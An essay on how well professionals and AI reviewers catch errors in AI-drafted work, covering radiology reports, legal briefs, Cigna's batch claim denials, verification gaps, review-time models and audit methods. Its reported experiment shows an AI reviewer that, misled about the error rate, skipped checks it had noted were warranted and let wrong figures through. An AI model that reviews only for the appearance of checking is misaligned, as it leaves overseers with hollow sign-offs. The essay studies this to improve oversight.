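# What professional review of AI output shows about the limits of human oversight

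## What professionals are asked to do when they check AI work

In professional review of AI output, a qualified reviewer checks work that an AI system has produced and then signs it. Radiologists do this with X-ray reports, lawyers with court papers, and doctors employed by insurers with decisions about payment. The signature, or sign-off, is a named person's formal approval, which lets the work take effect and makes that person answerable for it. Regulators and AI developers rely on the same arrangement when they promise that a human will approve what an AI system does. How much protection it gives depends on what the reviewer does in the minutes or seconds before signing.

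### A radiologist, a lawyer and an insurer's doctor

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first unaided and then, four weeks later, with commercial AI software. The software tagged each finding it detected and showed a probability and a heat map over the suspect area. The radiologist agreed or disagreed with each tag, and the tool copied the accepted findings into a structured report. The radiologist had to type in anything outside the software's list of ten conditions, such as a catheter or a bone lesion. To check the software's work properly, the radiologist has to read the whole film as though the tags were absent. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising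 the report was two minutes unaided. With the software, it was 32 seconds overall and 12 seconds for X-rays classed as normal.

The twelve-second figure may not be cause for alarm, because signing a report faster does not by itself make it worse. Some of the saved time was typing rather than looking, the radiologists had seen these films before, and the researchers did not test whether the reports were right. Other studies found smaller savings. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed a model at an American hospital system that drafted complete reports in a median of three seconds. Radiologists who edited its drafts spent about 160 seconds on each X-ray, down from 189, and colleagues who graded a sample of the reports blind found no drop in accuracy. In another study, summarised in the review *Artificial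 Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds while radiologists got better at spotting several conditions. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

A lawyer who asks an AI tool for a brief gets a polished document with correctly formatted citations, whether or not the cited cases exist. To check it properly, the lawyer pulls each case from a legal database, confirms that the quoted words are in it, reads enough to see that the court held what the brief claims, and makes sure that no later court has overruled it. The lawyer then looks for cases the brief should have cited but didn't, which is slower work. There is no standard time for these checks, but at an assumed ten minutes per case, a brief with thirty authorities takes five hours before the lawyer has looked for anything missing. Confirming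 only that the thirty cases exist takes far less time. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI, notes that lawyers already have good software for checking citations, but nothing comparable for identifying where a particular tool tends to go wrong on a particular task.

The insurer's doctor may see much less than either of them. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that cost $350. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, and one of its medical directors signed a letter saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, told his story in March 2023. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) reports that an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests Cigna considered acceptable for it, and company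 doctors then signed the denials in batches. The algorithm was a matching rule, much simpler than a language model. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna physician's description of the doctors' part: "We literally click and submit." According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, without opening the patient's file.

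A second investigation, Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024), suggests what a real check would have involved. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director, reviewed denials that nurses rather than software had drafted. She looked up guidelines, read medical studies and went through the patient's records, and as a result cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. Cigna's dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval that insurers often require before an expensive treatment. Cigna called that figure an average, but Day and others told ProPublica it was a maximum. Prior authorizations are a different kind of decision from the batch denials, but as a rough comparison, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each.

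### Ways of checking, and the errors each can find

The word "review" covers several activities that take very different amounts of work. A reviewer can redo the task, for example by reading a medical image afresh, researching a legal question from the beginning, or deciding a claim from the patient's records. A reviewer can also compare the output with its sources, looking up every citation or checking every sentence of a report against the image. Or a reviewer can read for plausibility, looking only at the output and stopping if something seems odd. Redoing everything gives up most of the time that the AI saved. The case for AI drafting therefore assumes that a less laborious check is good enough, which depends on the generator-verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and checking that it is right.

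Whether a reviewer catches an error depends partly on the kind of error. An error of commission is something wrong that is present in the output, such as an invented citation in a brief or a nonexistent lung nodule in an X-ray report. The reviewer can usually find it by comparing the output with the sources. A reviewer who reads only for plausibility will often miss it, because an invented case can have an ordinary name and a believable court and year.

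An error of omission is the absence of something the output needs. Williams cites a New York judge's complaint about AI-generated filings that omit binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division, the intermediate appeals court above the trial courts. Nothing in such a brief shows the reader that a case is missing. The medical equivalent is a finding left out of a report. Huang and colleagues screened almost 98,000 X-rays with an automatic alert for unexpected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The alert missed nine cases that radiologists had judged serious enough to call the patient's clinical team about. Radiologists had described nearly all of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but the model's draft reported no significant pneumothorax, so a doctor who read only the draft would have had no reason to look again.

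Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot satisfy a lawyer's duty "even in principle". This is slightly overstated, because an experienced litigator will notice when a famous case is missing, and a reviewer can easily find an allergy left out of a hospital discharge summary by comparing it with the patient's chart, which is finite. The argument is strongest where the possible sources have no clear boundary, as with case law, or where the reviewer doesn't know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

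AI output is easier to check in radiology. The source is an image on the same screen, and a radiologist who studies all of it both compares the draft with its source and redoes the work. The risk is that the radiologist looks only where the tags point. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the software had not flagged in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues reasonably take the removals as a sign of active oversight. The low rate of additions is harder to interpret. The software may have over-flagged and seldom missed anything, or the tags may have influenced where the radiologists looked. Without a measure of accuracy, the figures are consistent with both explanations.

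Omissions are also common. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) covers a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and false findings in 11.3%. For radiologists' reports, the figures were 17.8% and 9.7%. The AI reports were only slightly worse, so the people whose job is to correct such drafts leave out nearly as much when they write their own.

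Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence or one's own judgement. A radiologist shows it when she half-notices a shadow, sees that the software hasn't tagged it, and signs the film as normal. The Cigna doctors' conduct was different, because a doctor who never opens the file sees no evidence against the algorithm's suggestion. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe this second condition in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, where they warn that human review can survive in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to use it. More time per case would give the insurer's doctor a chance to disagree, but it might do little for the radiologist, who had already seen the shadow.

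The catch rate is the share of erroneous AI outputs that the reviewer notices and adequately corrects. An escaped error is one that remains after review, when someone uses the work. If 100 of 1,000 AI drafts contain one error each and the reviewer fixes 70 of them, the catch rate is 70% and 30 errors escape. The number of edits doesn't measure the catch rate or the number of escaped errors. For example, the 46.7% from Singapore counts every AI finding that a radiologist struck out, including any that were correct.

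### What the rules require of the person who signs

American lawyers start from Formal Opinion 512, the ethics guidance that the American Bar Association issued in 2024. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, and must verify its output. How thoroughly they must check depends, in a passage Williams quotes, on the tool "and the specific task that it performs". They may check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A commentator in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target", and the tool a lawyer used last month may now be, in effect, a different product. The objection is fair, but a lawyer who can never rely on past results must check everything in full each time, and then has little reason to use the tool.

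New York's courts have written a more specific duty. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added 22 NYCRR Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. It permits AI in preparing court papers and discourages judges from making lawyers disclose it. The duty to check is in a model rule that each judge may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper, including a person without a lawyer, must "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signers certify that they did the review and that the paper contains no such fabrications, and the court may punish those who fail to comply. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court revised its own rules for people who sign court papers (Black, 2026, *Florida joins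 New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

Williams argues that a certificate like New York's shows a court that a review occurred, but not whether it was effective. This understates what the rule does about invented cases, because it requires that there be none, but it is right about most other errors. For example, a brief that omits the controlling decision can still fully satisfy the model rule's certificate. The signer's older duties to be competent and to avoid false statements and frivolous arguments still apply, but they predate AI and don't set a level of checking either.

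Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as it currently appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it, which is a modest aim because the bias works partly by going unnoticed. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, the article comes closer to a numerical standard. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

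Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the later group, as the National Law Review notes, so European hospitals will probably have used AI to read X-rays for years before Article 14 applies to it.

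Opinion 512, Part 161 and Article 14 all require review or the means of review, but none sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch, a minimum time per case or a test that reviewers must pass. This comparison does not cover the laws in many US states that require an insurer's doctor to look at the patient's file. The omission is defensible because a partner who signs a junior lawyer's brief has never had to catch a set share of its errors either; the threat of sanctions is supposed to make the partner careful. That worked tolerably when a junior lawyer took a week to write the brief, but it is less clear that it works when AI produces a draft in a minute and the next one is already waiting.

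In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples is a radiologist correcting an AI-written report, and they intend the definition to also cover AI agents that act on their own over many steps. They warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. A professional's signature shows who is responsible for the work, but it may not show that anyone caught the errors. Radiologists and lawyers check work they could have done themselves, with their licences at stake. If they catch nearly all the errors, their review offers a tested model for human approval of more capable systems. If they don't, approval from someone who could not have done the work would probably be even less reliable.

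## When checking costs less than producing, and when it does not

Checking a piece of work is often much easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku may take a person half an hour, because many of the numbers they try turn out to be wrong, but checking that a completed grid repeats no number in any row, column or box takes only a minute or two. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that other tasks lack this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet can take years, though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

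### Why recognising an answer is easier than finding one

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generator-verifier gap. With facts, people find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it. With computation, the solver has to search many possible solutions, while the checker follows only one. A mathematician may look for years for a proof that a colleague can check in a week, and computers can now check some proofs unaided. Most computer scientists expect that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open. With matters of taste, a reader can tell that a brief is well argued without being able to write one.

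To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-source language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to confirm it for longer when later trained on unrelated material. But when further training replaced a fact with a new one, the models produced the new answer and still confirmed the old one. Lawyers run a similar risk with a case they remember from years ago, because recognising its name doesn't tell them whether a later court has overruled it.

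Checking can still be easier than producing when the work is hard. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems from three of the leading AI models of 2025, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. On all but a few problems, the models checking their own solutions judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Weaker models were poor checkers because they approved nearly every step, right or wrong. All three leading models also found errors more easily in solutions from the weakest of the three than in those from the other two.

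*Variation in Verification* (2025) raises the hope that developers may not need their most expensive models as checkers, because checking is often easier than producing. The results above qualify that hope. A checker can apparently be somewhat weaker than the producer, but Pandit and colleagues suggest that it may need some baseline ability to solve the problems itself. If the same is true of people, a reviewer who could not have done the work will tend to approve it.

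The marking took more than 500 person-hours, or about two and a half hours per solution including repeat reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models, took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. A tool can save a professional time if checking its output is faster than doing the work unaided. But people nearly always take longer to check the output than the AI takes to produce it, so reviewers can rarely keep up.

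Machine-learning researchers also use the term "generation-verification gap" for the failure to pick out correct answers that a model has generated. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each question in four standard tests 100 times. On average, at least one answer was right for 91.9% of the questions, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one for only 72.2%. The gap is the difference, 19.7 percentage points. The researchers' method combined the scores of 33 imperfect AI checkers, giving more weight to those it estimated to be more accurate. It picked a right answer for 87.7% of questions, which cut the gap to 4.2 points.

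The two meanings are easy to confuse, but they have opposite implications for a reviewer. A large difference in difficulty helps the reviewer because it makes checking easy relative to producing, whereas a large selection gap means that the checker is failing. Selecting also differs from signing off, because a selector succeeds by ranking a right answer above the wrong ones, while a lawyer with a single draft has to decide whether it is fit to file.

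### When checking means redoing the work

Checking loses much of its advantage over producing when the error is an omission because, as Williams argued, finding one can mean redoing the work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this effect in AI models, though not in people. They planted errors in answer keys, which list everything that should count as correct, by adding wrong entries or removing right ones. Models reviewing the keys noticed the additions six to seven times as often as the removals. The models also raised false alarms about correct keys. After accounting for these false alarms, the detection rates were 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for removals, and the rate for removals is too close to zero to rule out chance.

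The difficulty is much smaller when a simple rule determines what belongs on the list. When Chen and colleagues gave the models such a rule and asked them to write it as a short program, the programs picked out the right entries almost perfectly. Similarly, a law firm can use a checklist to find a missing exhibit, but not a missing precedent.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to argue more broadly that it is "incoherent" to promise both the time savings of automation and the safety of human judgement over the same work. Older police software gives an officer something narrow, such as a facial match or a risk score, with a known error rate. The officer adds context the software lacked and decides what to do, and nobody expects the officer to redo the calculation. A general-purpose model that summarises evidence or assesses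 a risk does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the tool redundant, or work it out independently, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using such models operationally until there is adequate evidence about how they behave in particular policing tasks.

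The argument equates knowing the answer with producing the document. An officer who attended an incident knows what happened and can correct a draft report faster than she can write one. In Huang and colleagues' study, radiologists had the whole image and still saved about 29 seconds per X-ray with AI drafts. Wei's more general reply is that people can do work in advance to make every later check quick. Anyone with the answer key can immediately check a proposed answer to a competition maths problem, and a programmer with thorough tests can check new code without reading all of it. Once an organisation has the key or the tests, it can use them on thousands of drafts.

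Someone still has to write the answer key, and AI may not do it well. When the open-source models in Chen and colleagues' study wrote tests for computer programs, the tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. In a new investigation, no one can prepare an answer key for what forty witness statements show together. Relins and Birks' dilemma is persuasive for that kind of open-ended synthesis, especially when the reviewer hasn't read the sources, but it is too strong as a claim about review in general.

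Even a reviewer with plenty of time can miss a flaw by not knowing what to look for. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* predicts that close research into almost any consumer product would reveal defects that buyers would pay to avoid if they knew about them. It attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, the view that such cases are rare. One response is to have another person or AI system search for flaws, since confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than discovering it, but this doesn't tell the reviewer whether any flaws remain.

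### How long to spend on a draft

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search for an error that may not be there. Lijo, an independent researcher, uses mathematics from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose a draft contains an error, and a reviewer who keeps looking needs κ minutes on average to find it. In the model, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). If κ is 5, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. A reviewer who hasn't yet found the error has a 63% chance of finding it in the next five minutes, however long they have already looked.

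A found error takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes later on, often of someone else's time. With a draft error rate of q, the expected total cost of checking for V minutes is:

V + q × (chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c)

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term. It also reduces the expected cost of errors by q(c − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes, an amount that shrinks as checking goes on. The reviewer should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at:

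V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the draft error rate is already below q†, checking isn't worth starting. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formula gives these results:

| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85 |
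| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5 |

The last column stays constant because the reviewer always stops when the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to q†. With a worse AI, that chance starts higher and the reviewer works longer to reduce it. A better AI shortens the review but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Before then, the catch rate falls steeply as the AI improves, so a low catch rate doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer is careless. Judging that requires auditing the finished work and counting the errors the reviewer missed.

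In this model, making drafts easier to check does more for quality than making them more accurate. If links to the sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, escaped errors would also halve, to 0.42 per 100 drafts, and the best checking time at a 10% draft error rate would drop from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. If an escaped error causes 600 minutes of losses but the reviewer or the employer bears only 70 of them, the same formula gives less than a minute of checking at a 10% draft error rate, and more than eight errors escape per 100 drafts. An insurer is in roughly this position when a patient bears most of the loss from a wrongly denied claim. The threat of sanctions gives a lawyer a reason to check more.

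Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when the true rate is 10%, checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and lets through 8.5 errors per 100 drafts instead of 0.85. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the repairs she no longer makes, but loses about 46 to the extra errors she misses, for a net loss of 33.5. In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the reviewer still does some checking. Overestimating it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure should err towards distrust.

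A reviewer can learn the true error rate only by checking. Lijo calculates that, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone must fully audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. This suggests what the American Bar Association's "reasonable basis" for checking less might require. If the vendor changes the model, the audit arguably has to start again.

The constant rate of escaped errors depends on several assumptions. Each draft contains at most one error that matters, and repairs always work. The reviewer knows the draft error rate, weighs the full harm of an escaped error, and reads for the planned time rather than stopping at the first problem. If the reviewer does stop at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain errors and 0.84% when 2% do, so slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. The escape rate also stops being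 constant under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors. The finding that over-trust does damage depends less on these assumptions. In all 12 comparisons using those alternatives, the over-trusting reviewer was at least as fast and let through at least as many errors.

The model also holds κ fixed, which may be too optimistic. If stronger AI systems make subtler mistakes, as Pandit and colleagues' results suggest, κ rises as q falls, and more errors escape even though the drafts contain fewer. But some errors, such as one involving a precedent the reviewer has never heard of, would escape however long she spent checking. These escape in proportion to the draft error rate, so a more accurate AI reduces them. The constant escape rate is best read as a warning against assuming that better drafts will produce better signed work, not as a forecast for any particular profession.

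### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page financial briefs written by AI. Each brief gave nine figures for three companies, and some contained an error that Lijo had inserted on purpose. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worth doing whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

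When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and everything in all reviews at rates of 10% or higher. Partial checks, which it rarely chose, can still catch errors: in a separate trial with fixed limits on lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the seeded errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

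To test over-trust, Lijo seeded errors in 30% of the drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the instructions' own accounting, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused a later loss of 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of another 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

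In these over-trust trials, all 16 errors that the reviewer missed came from reviews in which it never opened a line that exposed the mistake. Whenever it did open such a line, it corrected the error. This resembles the Cigna doctors' batch denials more than it resembles automation bias.

The experiment provides little evidence about the model's most surprising prediction, a constant rate of escaped errors, because the reviewer had only nine figures to check and nothing escaped once it had checked them all. The test also involved only one AI reviewer, whose costs were written into its instructions, and it provides no direct evidence about people. In one case, review was useless. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and a reviewer told nothing about its record checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost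 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

### More drafts for the same reviewers

The search model assumes reviewers can take as long as they need, but most have a fixed number of hours. With κ at 5, a reviewer who has 480 minutes a day for 40 drafts can give each one 12 minutes and will catch 91% of the errors. If the AI produces 400 drafts instead, each gets 1.2 minutes and the catch rate drops to 21%. At a draft error rate of 10%, expected escaped errors rise from 0.4 a day to about 31. If the AI also becomes ten times as accurate, so that 400 drafts contain as many errors as 40 did before, about three still escape each day because the reviewer has less time for each draft.

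Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that review becomes less thorough when the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs exceeds the reviewer time available. Naito describes this constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. After promotions cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

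Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the workload keeps compounding. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito applies this argument to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The argument doesn't apply to hospital diagnosis. Hospitals can still overload their radiologists, but the number of scans depends on the number of patients, not on the cost of AI drafts.

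Review time also limits how much AI can speed up a job, because even with an instant, perfect draft, the job can't take less time than the review. Lijo applies this to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional tasks, which compares AI models with human experts on quality, speed and cost. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most about 3.6 times faster (404/113.5), or 3.7 times with instant drafts.

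The benchmark's own estimates for GPT-5 were lower, at 1.12 times with one attempt and 1.39 with repeated attempts, because experts had to redo the tasks on which the draft fell short. The "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the ceiling would be almost the same for a perfect one, and only faster review can raise it. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade the work, and someone with good checking tools might need less. The benchmark also assumes that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory draft, so it doesn't measure the errors they miss.

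A reported speed-up also limits how much time reviewers can have spent checking. The radiologists in Singapore, for example, typically spent at most about a quarter as long on checking as they had needed to read and report a film unaided. The radiologists in Huang and colleagues' study saved much less time, so they could have spent nearly as long looking as before.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see how a decision turns out. A growing share of work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a region they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They argue that firms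 will still deploy AI there because, like the insurer, firms keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues' paper is theoretical and does not calibrate the two cost curves with data from any profession. It therefore gives a reason to expect the gap to widen but does not show how fast, or whether radiology and law are on the same path. The size of the gap depends heavily on how far the cost of checking can fall. Wei's answer keys and tests suggest that it can fall a long way for some tasks, and Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something an expert can examine quickly. They are warier of using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots.

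Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of capable reviewers. Professionals learn to recognise errors partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and firms are now giving some of that work to AI. They cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but that figure doesn't measure whether future reviewers will catch fewer errors.

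## How to measure the errors that get past a reviewer

The number of escaped errors in 1,000 pieces of AI work depends on two rates:

Escaped errors = 1,000 × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a tool gets 10% of 1,000 drafts wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, 60 errors get past the reviewer (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60). If a better tool gets 2% wrong and the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, 18 get past (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90). The second reviewer catches a much smaller share, but the signed work contains less than a third as many errors. Even without review, the better tool's drafts would contain only 20 errors.

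A catch rate therefore means little without the draft error rate. In the search model above, the catch rate falls as the AI improves, even when the reviewer behaves sensibly. The formula treats a misspelt name and a wrong dose alike, and it leaves out any mistakes that reviewers add while editing.

A hospital can count the drafts it received and the corrections its doctors made, but not the errors that nobody noticed. To measure those, someone has to plant errors in drafts, audit signed work, compare two reviewers, count appeals and complaints, or wait to see what happens to the patient or client.

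### Unaided professionals as the baseline

Eighteen escaped errors per 1,000 may be a good or poor result, depending on how many errors doctors make when working alone. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites estimated error rates of 3–5% in radiologists' day-to-day work and about 30% when researchers review old studies. Part of the difference may come from which films the researchers count. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists made errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, but on about 4% in an ordinary mix of normal and abnormal films. If one film in eight is abnormal and radiologists seldom err on the normal ones, these two figures describe the same performance.

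People who check other people's work also miss many errors. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents.

Lijo compares AI-assisted work with unaided work using a single number, the excess escaped errors. This is the share of AI-assisted work that still contains an error when the professional hands it over, minus the same share for unaided work. An independent auditor checks both kinds without knowing which is which. If 1.8% of AI-assisted reports contain an error and 4% of unaided ones do, the excess is −2.2 percentage points, so the tool has improved the work.

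When a tool saves time but lets through more errors, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the extra escaped errors per task to find the break-even time for dealing with each error. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three escaped errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18/0.03).

Comparing AI output with human work can change how we interpret the AI's error rate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a company's evaluation of its own AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Raters found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the consultation, in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. The difference was 11 percentage points, so a reader who saw only the 31% would blame the software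 for many errors that doctors also make, or that resulted from how the raters defined a hallucination.

### Seeded errors

Researchers who plant errors in drafts know how many there are and where, so they can calculate the catch rate directly. Planting errors also makes up for the scarcity of natural ones. At a draft error rate of 2%, 1,000 drafts contain about 20 errors. If reviewers catch two of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 32%.

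*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used this design to test AI checkers rather than lawyers, inserting citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Seeded-error studies need to report false alarms alongside the catch rate, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every citation.

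The result also depends on which errors the researchers plant. Williams notes that the checkers in the same study reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresentations of what a case says. A researcher who plants mostly invented cases will report a higher catch rate than one who plants mostly misrepresentations, even if the reviewers are the same.

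Reviewers may look harder than usual if they know they are being tested, and they learn to expect errors if half the drafts contain planted ones. The planted errors may also differ from the ones the tool makes. One remedy is to reuse real mistakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) analyses NASA experiments in which the organisers put back defects that authors had made while writing the documents or that engineers had discovered later in development. A hospital could do the same with errors from its own AI drafts, but only with those that somebody had found.

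### Blind independent audit

In an audit, a second professional redoes a random sample of work that someone has already signed, without knowing what the first person concluded or whether AI was involved. Their disagreements are used to estimate how many errors escaped review. An audit measures errors that occur naturally under normal working conditions. It can also reveal omissions, because the auditor works from the sources instead of the finished text. The auditor also needs the AI's original draft to calculate a catch rate.

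Auditors who check a reviewer's work can miss errors too. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* reports on 30 reviewers who judged whether patients had suffered an adverse event, meaning harm from their care. The study estimates that reviewers recognised 65% of the real events on average, with individuals ranging from 5.6% to 93.1%. On average, they correctly cleared 82% of the cases without an event.

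If 5% of the work is faulty, an auditor with those average abilities will flag about 20% of all the work, and about five in six of her flags will be wrong. Having several auditors vote on each case works much better. When at least 14 of the 30 reviewers saw an adverse event, the probability that there was one exceeded 99%, but few hospitals can spare even 14 doctors for an audit.

Routine peer review among colleagues can produce much lower figures. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot in which radiologists disagreed with 0.7% of each other's reports. Other studies using the same scale found disagreement rates of 2.9–4.4%. Most of the difference was in the lowest grade of disagreement. Suggested explanations include individual scoring habits and the mix of scans, so the low figure doesn't show that these radiologists were more accurate.

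### Two reviewers and the errors both miss

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed. The method comes from the study of animal populations. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch carry marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) extends the method to any search by two people for a finite number of items.

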